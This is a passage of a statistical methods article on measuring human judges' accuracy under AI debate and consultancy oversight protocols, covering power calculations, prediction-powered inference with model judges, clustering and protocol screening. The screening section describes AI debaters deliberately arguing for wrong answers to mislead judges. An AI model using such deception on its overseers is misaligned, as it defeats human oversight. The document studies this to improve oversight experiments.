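Human judges scored 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy on Khan and colleagues' hidden stories. Telling those two rates apart takes about 218 independent judgements per protocol, and telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090. Several judgements from one person would count for less than the same number from different people.

Results near 50% vary more, so they need larger samples. To detect the difference Carro and colleagues observed between debate and consultancy (57.6% against 48.8%), a team would need about 500 people per protocol, but they had 92 and 80. Even if the true difference was as large as observed, a direct comparison had only about a 21% chance of reaching significance.

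Basing this calculation on screening results is risky. A team that expected people to match GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the hidden stories (76% and 54%) would collect 70 human judgements per protocol. People actually scored 88% and 78%, and a sample of that size would detect this smaller difference only about 36% of the time.

Using the same questions under both protocols can reduce the number of human judgements needed without using a model. If human results on the same question had a correlation of 0.2 across the two protocols, that number would fall from 218 to about 175.

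### The (1 − ρ²) floor

Kim starts from the number of human judgements that a study would need with people alone, n*, and works out how many it needs if a model also judges N items, including those that people judge. Rearranged, her formula is

n = n* × (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² × n*/N)

In Kim's example, an investigator needs the precision of 200 human ratings and estimates ρ² at 0.70 from earlier data. This takes 65 human ratings if there are 2,000 model ratings, and about 93 if there are only 400.

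As N grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the number of human ratings needed approaches n* × (1 − ρ²). In the example this minimum is 60, so going from 2,000 model ratings to millions would save only 5 more human ratings. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives the same rule for comparisons between two groups. The table applies the rule to the two power calculations above, assuming that ρ² is the same under both protocols. The last column is rounded to the nearest ten.

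| ρ² | Judgements per protocol, 88% against 78% | Judgements per protocol, 80% against 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 218 | 1,090 |
| 0.2 | 174 | 870 |
| 0.4 | 131 | 650 |
| 0.5 | 109 | 550 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 330 |

When ρ² differs between protocols, its value for the protocol with more variable human results has a larger effect on how many judgements are needed. Of the 218 judgements, 83 are needed because of variation after debate and 135 because of variation after consultancy. A model that predicts human results well after consultancy therefore saves more human judgements than one that predicts them equally well after debate.

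Chen, Guo and Li point out that researchers often can't choose N freely. In a debate experiment, the number of suitable questions may limit it. With a ρ² of 0.4 and 2,000 questions per protocol, the first comparison needs 137 human judgements per protocol, close to the floor of 131. With 400 questions it needs 167. For the second comparison, 400 questions are too few if each is used once per protocol, because even having humans judge all of them would give far fewer than 1,090 judgements.

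### Why ρ² is often low

When both results are either right or wrong, a difference in accuracy between people and the model limits ρ². If people are right on 88 of 100 debates and the model on 76, the correlation is highest when people are right on all 76 debates that the model gets right. Both are right on those 76 debates, both are wrong on 12, and only people are right on the other 12. People and the model therefore agree on 88% of debates, the highest agreement possible with these accuracies.

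The covariance is 0.76 − 0.88 × 0.76 = 0.0912. The variances are 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056 for people and 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.1824 for the model, so

ρ² = 0.0912² / (0.1056 × 0.1824) = 0.43

The model can't do better because it is wrong on 24 debates and people are wrong on only 12, so at least half of its mistakes fall on debates that people get right.

In general, the cap is the odds for the lower accuracy divided by the odds for the higher accuracy, where the odds are the share right divided by the share wrong. Here the cap is (76/24) / (88/12) = 0.43. The next table gives the cap for the three studies with both kinds of judge.

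| Task and protocol | People right | Model right | Highest possible ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, debate (GPT-4-Turbo) | 88% | 76% | 0.43 |
| Hidden stories, consultancy (GPT-4-Turbo) | 78% | 54% | 0.33 |
| COVID-19 claims, debate (Qwen2.5-7B) | 70.1% | 70.7% | 0.97 |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy (Qwen2.5-7B) | 60.0% | 51.7% | 0.71 |
| Little-known developments, debate (Claude Sonnet 4) | 57.6% | 78.9% | 0.36 |
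| Little-known developments, consultancy (Claude Sonnet 4) | 48.8% | 76.6% | 0.29 |

On the hidden stories, perfect use of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts would have reduced the number of human judgements needed from 218 to about 137 per protocol. The cap also applies when the model is more accurate than people, as Claude was.

The actual ρ² can be far below the cap. On the COVID-19 claims, people and the default model gave the same verdict 67.9% of the time after debate. Since both were right about 70% of the time, this implies a ρ² of about 0.05. After consultancy, they agreed 52.2% of the time, which implies a ρ² close to zero. Detecting the difference in human accuracy found in that study (70.1% after debate, 60.0% after consultancy) would take about 346 human judgements per protocol, or about 337 with unlimited verdicts from these models.

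High agreement between the model and people doesn't guarantee that a team will need fewer human judgements. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that at any level of agreement from 50% to just under 100%, ρ² can be zero even when the model has no overall bias. If people and the model are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of items. The team doesn't know that the two are equally accurate, and finding out takes as much human data as measuring human accuracy directly.

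Sensitivity and specificity are more informative, and can be combined into J, their sum minus 1. Dorner and colleagues prove that if J is positive, ρ² lies between 4h(1 − h) × J² and J, where h is human accuracy. In the previous section's debate example, J was 0.53 and h was 0.86, which puts ρ² between 0.13 and 0.53. The actual value was 0.17. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, too, the savings were much closer to the lower bound than the upper.

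### Graded scores

A yes/no verdict doesn't show how close the model came to the right answer. Suppose that in the example with a cap of 0.43, the model also outputs a probability for the correct answer, which is 0.90 on the 76 debates it gets right, 0.45 on the 12 that only the person gets right and 0.10 on the 12 that both get wrong. Its verdicts are unchanged, but using the probabilities raises ρ² to 0.73. The number of human judgements needed then falls to 27% of the original instead of 57%.

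Graded scores help here because the model was nearly undecided on the debates that people got right and confidently wrong on those that people got wrong. They would help little, if at all, if the model's confidence were unrelated to human mistakes.

Dorner and colleagues tested graded scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They used the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B gave to the four answer options to estimate other AI systems' accuracy. Graded scores consistently saved more true labels than the same model's yes/no verdicts did.

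### The factor-of-two theorem

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem applies when a team wants to estimate how often a new AI system answers correctly, using a few expensive true labels and many labels from an older model acting as judge. The judge marks each answer right or wrong, and agreement is the share of its marks that are correct. If agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the new system's accuracy, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the team can save at most half of the true labels.

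When each result is either right or wrong, no unbiased correction that uses only the marks is more precise than PPI++, so the limit applies to all such corrections.

A small example shows where the one half comes from. Suppose the new system gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and the judge mismarks 10 answers. The arrangement that helps most is one in which the judge catches all 10 of the system's mistakes and also rejects 10 correct answers. It then rejects 20 answers, half of them wrongly. The 80 accepted answers are all correct, so no uncertainty remains about them, but each rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong. The remaining variance is 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at the start. So

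ρ² = 1 − 0.05 / 0.09 = 0.44

If the system's accuracy is b and the judge makes equally many errors, the same steps give ρ² = 1 − 1/(2b), which approaches one half as b approaches 1. The full proof uses calculus to show that, for given levels of accuracy and agreement, ρ² is highest when the judge catches either all of the system's mistakes or none of them. If it catches none, ρ² is at most 1/9.

That second case can happen in practice. If a new system is right on every question the judge gets right, then on questions with two possible answers the judge shares all of the system's mistakes and marks them as correct. The effective sample size then grows by at most 12.5%.

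A shorter proof extends the theorem to graded scores. It assumes calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers rated 70% likely to be right are right 70% of the time. The average squared error of such probabilities is exactly half the judge's expected error rate. If that rate is at least 1 − b, the average squared error is at least (1 − b)/2, which is at least half of the original variance, b(1 − b).

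A better model judge can save more human judgements. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates can increase the effective sample size up to fourfold, and one that makes a tenth as many can increase it up to twentyfold.

The savings that Dorner and colleagues observed were mostly smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B served as judges. The effective sample size more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and the gain was often far less than a doubling. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, GPT-4's judgements at most nearly doubled the effective sample size, and only for some systems. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gain stayed below a factor of two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. Dorner and colleagues also report that earlier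 studies using PPI rarely gained more than 50%. All of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may do better on the same systems.

### Whether the theorem applies to human verdicts

In an oversight experiment, researchers want to measure people's accuracy. The algebra still works, because it holds for any two right-or-wrong results. If people and the model agree on at least half of the items, but no more often than people are right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5.

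The premise holds for some of the published experiments. On the hidden stories, people were right 88% of the time after debate, and they agreed with GPT-4-Turbo at most 88% of the time. On the COVID-19 claims, agreement after debate was 67.9% and human accuracy was 70.1%.

A model judge can save a team more than half of its human judgements without being more accurate than people. This can easily happen when the questions are hard for people, as they usually are in oversight. Suppose that people and the model are each right 60% of the time and agree on 90% of debates. Agreement is then well above human accuracy, and ρ² is 0.63, which puts the possible saving above half.

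Dorner and colleagues could assume the premise because a newly released system is often better than the models that judge it. Human judges don't improve with each new release, and many current models are more accurate than the people in these studies. But a more accurate model isn't necessarily better at predicting human results. In the COVID-19 study, human personas made GPT-4o more accurate after debate, but the agreement figures imply that ρ² fell from about 0.05 to about 0.02.

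To save many human judgements, a model has to predict which debates people will get wrong. PPI can use such predictions from any source, including a model that knows the answer and so is not a judge. For example, a team could show a model the correct answer and ask how likely a layperson is to choose it after reading the debate. These predictions could have a higher ρ² than a judge's verdicts. Dorner and colleagues also expect savings beyond a factor of two where there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator.

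### Thresholds for ρ²

Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.6. At that level, the effective sample size in Arawjo's simulations was about 1.57 times the number of human labels on average, and 1.36 times in the least favourable case. At a ρ² of 0.6, it was about 2.3 times. Below a ρ² of 0.2 (a κ of roughly 0.43), Arawjo advises dropping the model's scores and analysing the human labels alone, because the gain at that point can be as low as 6%.

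By this standard, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on the hidden stories would have been barely worth using after debate, even if ρ² had reached its maximum possible value of 0.43. After consultancy, ρ² could be at most 0.33, which is below the recommended level.

Kim is more willing to use a weak model. She argues that even a modest ρ² reduces the number of human reviews needed, and that high agreement is not required. The difference matters less in the hybrid design, because screening has already produced the model's verdicts. A team with several hundred human judgements loses almost nothing by including those verdicts, but with only a few dozen, errors in estimating the model's weight can cancel the gain.

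According to *No Free Lunch*, using the same human judgements to estimate both the weight and the result also introduces a bias and tends to make the intervals too narrow. To avoid this, a team can split the human sample in half, estimate the weight from each half and apply it to the other. For normally distributed scores, the model then helps only if ρ² is greater than 1 / (n/2 − 2). This threshold is about 0.17 with 16 human judgements and 0.08 with 30.

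Arawjo's minimum of 15 human labels per condition, and the recommended 30, are meant to keep the statistics reliable, but they are too few to detect a typical protocol effect. If human accuracy under the better protocol is 88%, the smallest difference that 30 human judgements per protocol can detect with 80% power is about 30 percentage points. Unlimited model judgements with a ρ² of 0.4 would reduce that to about 23 points, still more than twice the human effect in any of the three studies. Arawjo also calculates that with 30 human labels, 300 model scores and a ρ² of 0.4, the model scores add the equivalent of only about 17 human labels.

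### Choosing which items people judge

A team may also need fewer human judgements overall if it samples more heavily where the model predicts human results poorly. In this method, called stratified sampling, the team divides the items into groups, or strata, draws a random sample from each at a different rate, and applies the weighting described in the previous section.

In Kim's example, a model rates 1,000 items in two groups of 500. Its ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.3 in the other, and the study needs the precision of 200 human ratings. The design that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. A bad allocation, with 150 ratings from the first group and 45 from the second, takes 195 to reach the same precision.

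The saving is small because the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of 1 − ρ². The model leaves 3.5 times as much variation unexplained in the second group as in the first, but people should judge the second group at less than twice the rate of the first. In Kim's calculations, stratification saved up to 12.9% of human ratings when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saved little more than 2%. Savings were larger when most items belonged to the group that the model predicted well.

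In an oversight experiment, the team knows which debates the model judged correctly and can group them accordingly. In the previous section's example, people were right on 94.6% of the debates that the model got right and on 61.5% of those it got wrong. Human results are much less predictable in the second group, so the best design would take about 41% of the human sample from it, even though it contained only 24% of the debates. With that design, about 87 human judgements would give the same precision as 100 sampled at a single rate and combined with the model's verdicts by PPI++.

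Stratification doesn't usually overcome the factor-of-two limit. Dorner and colleagues treated the 57 subjects in MMLU as strata. When GPT-4 judged two stronger systems, the gain from its labels stayed below a factor of two in every subject. When Claude judged GPT-4, a weaker model, the gain exceeded a factor of two in only 6 subjects.

A team can extend this idea by giving each item its own sampling probability. Unell and colleagues describe work that samples items according to how much each is expected to add to the estimate's variance. For example, a team might sample a debate more often when several model judges disagree about it. But it can't send people only the most uncertain debates, because the correction requires every debate to have a known chance of selection above zero. Kim also distinguishes this from active learning, where researchers choose items for people to label in order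 to train a better model. In a confirmation study, the team wants to measure the human results themselves.

### If the pilot overestimates ρ²

To use any of these formulas, a team needs an estimate of ρ² before the main study, usually from a pilot in which people and the model judge the same items. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can overestimate ρ² and lead the team to collect too few human judgements.

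Suppose a team wants to tell 88% from 78%, and its pilot suggests a ρ² of 0.7, so it collects 65 human judgements per protocol instead of 218. If ρ² is really 0.4, the effective sample size is about 109 and the power is 51% instead of the planned 80%. If ρ² is 0.2, the power is about 40%. PPI still gives a valid margin of error in both cases, but the study is much more likely to be inconclusive than the team planned for.

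Such errors are likely with small pilots. If the true ρ² is 0.17, a pilot of 30 shared debates could plausibly give an estimate anywhere from about 0 to 0.45, and a pilot of 100 anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.32. Keeping the best of several models or prompts makes them more likely.

Choosing the pilot items more carefully may reduce the number of human judgements needed. Unell and colleagues' selection method needed 32.5% fewer annotations than random selection to estimate a model judge's reliability equally well across 15 datasets. On one medical dataset, that would have saved $1,041.67 in expert time. They tested four measures of reliability, including rank correlations, but not ρ², for which the saving may be different.

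Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of ρ², or calculating the human sample size for a range of plausible values. Researchers can also check a pilot estimate of ρ² against the cap, which depends only on the two accuracies. If people are expected to be right about 88% of the time and the model 76%, a pilot ρ² of 0.7 for yes/no verdicts can't be correct.

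## How many different people are needed

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that every judgement is independent. But one person usually judges many debates, and a careless or gullible judge affects the results of all of them. A hundred judgements from ten people are therefore weaker evidence about people in general than a hundred from a hundred people.

### Judgements from the same person

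Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if one person's results are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each person is either always right or always wrong. When each person gives m judgements, the variance of average accuracy is larger than it would be with independent judgements by a factor called the design effect:

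design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

In the final test by Khan and colleagues, 21 people gave 953 judgements, or about 45 each. With an ICC of 0.05, chosen for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 44.4 × 0.05 = 3.2, so the 953 judgements give roughly as much information about average accuracy as 300 independent ones. A 95% interval calculated as if all 953 were independent would contain the true accuracy only about 73% of the time.

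Modest differences in accuracy between people can produce an ICC of 0.05. For right-or-wrong results, the ICC is the variance of people's true accuracies divided by p(1 − p), where p is average accuracy. The judges in this test were right 83% of the time, so an ICC of 0.05 corresponds to a standard deviation in their true accuracies of √(0.05 × 0.83 × 0.17), or about 8 percentage points.

The next table shows the effective sample size of 900 judgements, rounded to the nearest ten.

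| People | Judgements each | ICC 0.02 | ICC 0.05 | ICC 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 480 | 280 | 170 |
| 60 | 15 | 700 | 530 | 380 |
| 180 | 5 | 830 | 750 | 640 |
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |

However many judgements each person gives, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of people divided by the ICC. With 21 people and an ICC of 0.05, the limit is 420.

The COVID-19 study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, is less affected. Its participants judged 8.8 debates each on average, so with an ICC of 0.05, its 448 debate sessions would carry about as much information as 320 independent ones. Some of its tests still seem to treat sessions as independent. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a right answer in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions, and the reported z of −4.21 is what the ordinary formula gives for independent sessions.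 A design effect of 1.4 would change z to about −3.6, which is still highly significant, but a result closer to the threshold might no longer be significant after the same correction.

### Comparing protocols within a person

Clustering adds less uncertainty to the estimated protocol effect if the same people judge under both protocols. Suppose 20 people judge 24 debates each and another 20 people judge 24 consultancies each. Average accuracy is 88% after debate and 78% after consultancy, and people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points under each protocol. The standard error of the protocol effect is about 3.5 points, partly because one group may happen to contain better judges.

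Now suppose 20 people each judge 24 debates and 24 consultancies. Subtracting each person's accuracy after consultancy from their accuracy after debate removes differences in general ability. The standard error falls to about 2.3 points, even though the study uses half as many people.

That figure assumes that everyone benefits equally from debate. If people's true accuracies under the two protocols correlate at only 0.5, the protocol effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error then rises to about 3.0 points. With 20 people, it can't fall below 8/√20, or 1.8 points, even if they judge thousands of debates. Detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power requires a standard error of about 1.8 points, so 20 people would be too few for any realistic number of judgements.

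People seem to respond differently to the same protocol. Khan and colleagues found that judges' accuracy varied more after consultancy than after debate, because some judges did much worse than others against consultants who argued for the wrong answer. Chance explains part of this, since each judge met only about 11 such consultants. The COVID-19 study may provide another example, since debate had a larger advantage among mainstream judges, but that difference was not significant.

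Researchers can allow for such differences with a mixed-effects model, a regression in which people can differ in general ability (a random intercept) and in how they respond to the protocol (a random slope). Leaving out the slope when responses vary makes the standard error too small, but including it when they don't can reduce statistical power. *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) examines this trade-off by simulating experiments in which the slopes range from identical to highly variable.

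### Questions are a sample too

A team that tests debate on 47 questions usually wants to know whether debate helps on other questions of the same kind. If so, it should treat the questions as a sample, as it does the judges. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), this makes sense if the researcher could have chosen other questions, even if the ones used were not drawn strictly at random.

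The number of questions also limits precision. Suppose that debate's true advantage has a standard deviation of 15 points from one question to another. With 47 questions, the standard error can't fall below 15/√47, or 2.2 points, so even an unlimited number of judges couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than about 6 points. With 16 questions, as in five of Khan and colleagues' seven preliminary experiments, the smallest reliably detectable effect is about 10.5 points. *Power contours* (2019), a paper on sample sizes in psychology, makes the same general point about designs in which many participants respond to the same items.

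Experiments that ignore one of these limits can easily be too small. *What did we learn from forty years of research on semantic interference?* (2020) used random slopes for both participants and items to reanalyse past psycholinguistic experiments, and estimated that most had less than 80% power. Teams can plan for both kinds of variation by using the formula for the number of participants in *Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2024). Simulated studies planned with this formula for 90% power achieved 88 to 90%.

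Related questions form clusters as well. Khan and colleagues used only one question per story with human judges, so their 47 questions came from 47 stories. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims on only ten topics, and the false claims within each topic all followed from the same false general belief. In one condition, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, with a 95% interval of 49 to 67% after allowing for topics. The reported percentages imply that there were 89 people, and the ordinary formula, which ignores topics, gives an interval of about 48 to 69% for that number. Clustering by topic made little visible difference, but ten topics are too few to measure its effect well.

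### A few trained judges or many new ones

Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues made nearly opposite choices about how to collect human judgements.

| | Khan and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21, selected from 30 | 507 |
| Debates or consultancies per person | About 45 in the final test | 1 |
| Comparison between protocols | Within each person | Between different people |
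| Preparation | Several weeks of training and earlier experiments | Instructions only |

In Khan and colleagues' final test, every judge worked under all four protocols: debate and consultancy, each with and without questions from the judge. A rotating schedule called a Latin square determined which questions a judge saw under which protocol, so different judges saw the same question under different protocols. Each question received four to eight judgements under each protocol, but no judge saw a question twice. This schedule balanced judge ability and question difficulty across protocols. The researchers also generated a new transcript for every judge, so one unusually good or bad debate couldn't affect several verdicts.

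The 953 test judgements were 15% of the 6,476 collected. Training and filtering took up to 1,440, with 30 people answering 24 questions in each phase. The seven preliminary experiments took another 2,362, and the direct-answering baseline and a test of weaker debaters added 999. Judges earned $35 an hour for more than a thousand hours of work, or at least $35,000 in total. That is about $5.40 per judgement collected, or $37 per judgement in the final test.

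If training is expensive, it makes sense to get many judgements from each person. For estimating average accuracy, the cheapest number per person is

m = √[(cost of adding a person / cost of one judgement) × (1 − ICC) / ICC]

Khan and colleagues used about 69 training and filtering judgements for each judge they kept. With an ICC of 0.05, the best number of judgements per person, m, is √(69 × 19), or about 36, which is close to the 45 they collected. If adding a person takes only as much work as one extra judgement, as it might on an online platform, the best m is about 4. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't justify collecting just one judgement per person. Carro and colleagues did so to prevent one debate from influencing how people judged the next.

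This influence is called carry-over. In one form of it, judges may learn facts from one debate that help them with another. One result suggests this is possible: people who answered about a related claim did about as well as people who answered about the debated claim itself, although the first group's improvement was not significant. This is a particular concern in the COVID-19 study, where each participant judged several claims about a single subject. Khan and colleagues prevent it by limiting each judge to one question per story.

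Judges can also learn patterns in the experiment. If exactly half of a judge's consultants argued for the wrong answer, a judge who had believed the first several should distrust the rest. Khan and colleagues avoided this by choosing each consultant's side at random. Some judges then met more dishonest consultants than others, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two.

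Practice changes judges too. After the training phase, Khan and colleagues stopped telling judges whether their judgements were correct, which limits learning but doesn't prevent it. By the final test, the average judge had made about 160 judgements. Their results therefore come from experienced judges, while Carro and colleagues' results come from people judging their first debate. Which results are more relevant depends on whether future overseers would do this work regularly.

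Long experiments can tire people. Khan and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in their final test and found that inattention had contributed to 25% of those after debate and 11% of those after consultancy. Because judges made fewer mistakes after debate, this amounts to roughly 3% of all debate judgements and 2% of all consultancy judgements. The review doesn't show how much of this inattention fatigue caused, but it gives little reason to think that fatigue strongly favoured one protocol.

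Selecting judges improves the data but makes the results less general. Khan and colleagues filtered their judges partly by agreement and not by accuracy, but they later found that both measures ranked the judges in nearly the same order. The filter therefore probably left a group that was both more accurate and more alike than the original 30. A lower ICC makes the results more precise, but they apply only to people who would pass the same filter.

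With 507 people, Carro and colleagues could compare those who started with true general beliefs to those who started with false ones, which would be hard with 21 people. Their sample was still limited to English-speaking Prolific users with a 95% approval rate.

Their design can't remove differences in ability from the comparison between debate and consultancy, so it needs many participants. They planned for at least 200, or 20 for each combination of five conditions and two kinds of prior belief. They assumed that prior belief would have a "medium" effect on the differences between protocols (f = 0.25). In a simple comparison of two groups with accuracy near 50%, that would be a difference of 25 percentage points. The study exceeded its minimum, but as the previous section showed, its debate and consultancy groups were too small to establish a difference of about 9 points.

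Each person answered before and after the debate. Comparing these answers removes much of the variation between people, but committing to an answer beforehand may make someone less willing to change it.

Judgements may also not be independent even when each person gives only one. If every group in the human discussion condition had three members who always agreed in the end, the 127 people in that condition would count as only about 42 independent judges. Carro and colleagues used tests that treat each discussion group as a cluster.

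### What standard PPI intervals miss

The usual PPI++ formula treats each human judgement as independent, so its intervals are too narrow when a few people judge many items. A model judge also can't compensate for having too few people. Its verdicts help predict which debates people will find hard, but they contain no information about whether a particular person is a good judge if researchers assign debates to people at random.

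The hypothetical team from the section on PPI had 100 human judgements with 86% accuracy, and the model's verdicts raised the effective sample size to 120. The table shows what happens if fewer people supply those 100 judgements and the ICC is 0.05.

| Source of the 100 judgements | Standard error, people only (points) | Standard error, PPI++ (points) | Effective sample size, people only | Effective sample size, PPI++ |
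|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 1 each | 3.5 | 3.2 | 100 | 120 |
| 10 people, 10 each | 4.2 | 3.9 | 69 | 78 |
| 4 people, 25 each | 5.1 | 4.9 | 45 | 49 |

The usual formula would give a standard error of 3.2 points in all three cases. With ten people, its 95% interval would contain the true accuracy about 89% of the time, and with four people about 79%. The model's contribution also shrinks across the three cases, from the equivalent of 20 extra human judgements to 9 and then 4.

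*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) adapted PPI++ to clustered data and tested the new method on television news, where a face recognition system identified politicians on screen. The 95% confidence intervals from standard PPI++ contained the true value less than 60% of the time, while coverage with the new intervals could reach 95%.

Their method adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. If ten results from one person are each 0.1 above the average, squaring the deviations and then adding them gives 0.1, but adding them first and then squaring the total gives 1. The larger figure reflects that the ten results deviate in the same direction. The method also uses these cluster totals to choose λ, the weight on the model's verdicts.

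An earlier method by Kluger and colleagues uses repeated resampling and requires each cluster to be fully labelled or fully unlabelled. Broska and Howes give a direct formula that also works when only some items in a cluster have labels. The formula is useful if a team generates several debates on each question and people judge only some of them, since each question is then a partly labelled cluster.

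Clustering by person is less straightforward, because debates that only the model judged don't belong to any person. If those debates are independent of the ones people judged, a team can calculate the variance in two parts. For each debate a person judged, the team subtracts λ times the model's result from the person's result, then calculates the variance of these differences, clustered by person. It then adds the usual variance of the model's results on the remaining debates.

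Both approaches require the clusters to be independent. In Khan and colleagues' final test, all 21 people judged the same 47 questions, so clustering by person alone would miss variation between questions, and vice versa. A team can reduce this problem by giving each person different questions, or it can use a method that allows for both kinds of cluster.

Broska and Howes' guarantee depends on having many clusters, and here each person is a cluster. With only 20 or so people, even cluster-based intervals tend to be too narrow, and having the same people judge more debates doesn't fix this. A team that can afford to recruit more people should therefore spread the same number of judgements across more of them.

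## Screening many protocols and confirming a few

Human testing catches useless protocols that pass the model screen but not good ones that the screen rejects, so the two mistakes need different safeguards.

### From a long list to a human test

Suppose a team has 20 protocols and can afford to test four of them with people. It would work in this order:

1. The team lists all the variants before it runs anything. If it tries five prompts for each protocol and keeps the best, it is really screening 100 variants, and the list should include them all.
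2. It writes down the shortlist rule, such as "the four protocols with the highest average accuracy across three judge models". Someone who writes the rule after seeing the scores can bend it towards a favourite.
3. The model judges work through every protocol on the same screening questions, with fixed prompts and model versions.
4. The team applies the rule and freezes the shortlisted protocols, including the debater models, prompts, word limits and instructions to judges.
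5. It draws new questions that played no part in tuning or screening, and generates new arguments on them.
6. People judge the shortlisted protocols and a baseline on the new questions, with protocols assigned at random. The model judges also work through new questions if the team plans to use PPI.
7. The team runs the analysis that it wrote down before it collected any human data.

Khan and colleagues followed part of this procedure. They tuned their debaters' prompts in small tournaments with a fixed model judge, then compared 20 debaters on 291 questions in a larger tournament. The larger tournament matched debaters of similar strength, so it needed only 40 pairings instead of the 190 needed to match every debater with every other. Meanwhile, people judged debates in a series of smaller experiments, partly to check debaters that had looked promising with model judges. The final human test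 used questions that the judges hadn't seen.

The stages overlapped, however. The large tournament ran from 18 to 29 December 2023 and the final human test began on 20 December, so earlier tournaments presumably guided the choice of debater. The researchers also periodically revised the model judge's prompt as the debaters improved. More importantly, they screened only debaters and prompts, and tested all four main protocols with human judges. The study therefore can't show whether a model screen would have picked the right protocols.

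A screen based on judge accuracy can go wrong. When Khan and colleagues gave the dishonest debater its own prompt with tips on deception, judge accuracy rose, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. A debater trying to mislead the judge wouldn't do that. The researchers therefore tuned debaters by how often they won when arguing both sides, which doesn't reward conceding. A team that screens by accuracy should at least read some transcripts from the top-scoring protocols before freezing them.

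### Why the best score is too high

Suppose the model judge has a true accuracy of 70% under all 20 protocols, and the team tests each protocol on 200 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors, or about 6 points, above the true value. The team would therefore report about 76% for the top-scoring protocol, even though it is no better than the other 19.

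This selection bias grows with the number of protocols and shrinks with the number of questions. It would be about 8 points with 100 protocols, and about 2 points with 20 protocols and 2,000 questions each. Using the same questions for every protocol also reduces the bias, because an easy set raises all the scores. If results on the same question had a correlation of 0.3 between protocols, the bias would fall from 6 points to about 5.

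Picking the top scorer from many options overstates its accuracy much more when the test is small. Arawjo gives the example of a developer who has to choose among 40 combinations of 8 models and 5 prompts with only 30 test items. If every combination were truly 70% accurate, the highest score could be up to 17 points too high.

Retesting the winning protocol on new questions removes this error, because its luck on the first set doesn't carry over. On average, it would score 70% on the new set. Retesting doesn't remove the model judge's own bias. If a protocol really raises the model's accuracy to 76% while human judges' accuracy stays at 70%, the model will score about 76% on every new set of questions, and only human judgements will reveal the gap.

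PPI can also reintroduce selection bias. In the earlier debate example, the best weight on the model's verdicts was 0.31. If a team used the winning protocol's screening score as the model's overall accuracy, and selection had inflated that score by 6 points, the estimate of human accuracy would rise by 0.31 × 6, or nearly 2 points. The extra model verdicts should therefore come from new questions too.

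### How much a model screen is worth

The value of a screen depends on r, the correlation across protocols between a protocol's effect on model judges and its effect on people. r differs from ρ², which compares results item by item. A model might be poor at predicting which debates people get wrong but still rank protocols well, or the reverse.

If the two effects follow a bivariate normal distribution and the team measures the model's effects without error, a protocol whose model effect is z standard deviations above average has a human effect that averages r × z standard deviations above average. Choosing the protocol with the largest model effect therefore yields, on average, r times the gain from choosing the one with the largest true human effect.

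If human effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of 20 protocols is on average 1.87 × 4, or 7.5, points better for people than a typical one. If model and human effects correlate at r = 0.5, the protocol that scores highest with the model judge is on average only 3.7 points better. The table compares this gain with the average gain, in points, from testing several protocols on people and keeping the best, assuming for now that the human results are exact.

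| How the team chooses | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the model's top scorer | 1.5 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Tests four random protocols with people | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Tests the model's top four with people | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Tests all 20 with people | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

At an r of 0.5, the shortlist achieves about 85% of the possible gain with a fifth of the human testing. At 0.2, the screen adds only one point to what the team would get from four random protocols. Noise in real human results also reduces the gain. With 200 judgements per protocol and accuracy around 80%, the average gain from the top four at an r of 0.5 falls from 6.4 to about 5.6 points.

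Sampling noise in the screen lowers r, the correlation between model and human effects across protocols. If the model's true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points and each protocol is scored on 200 questions, an r of 0.5 falls to an effective 0.42. With 2,000 questions, it falls only to 0.49. Beyond that, more model judgements can barely improve the choice of protocols, because nearly all the remaining error comes from real differences between the model and people.

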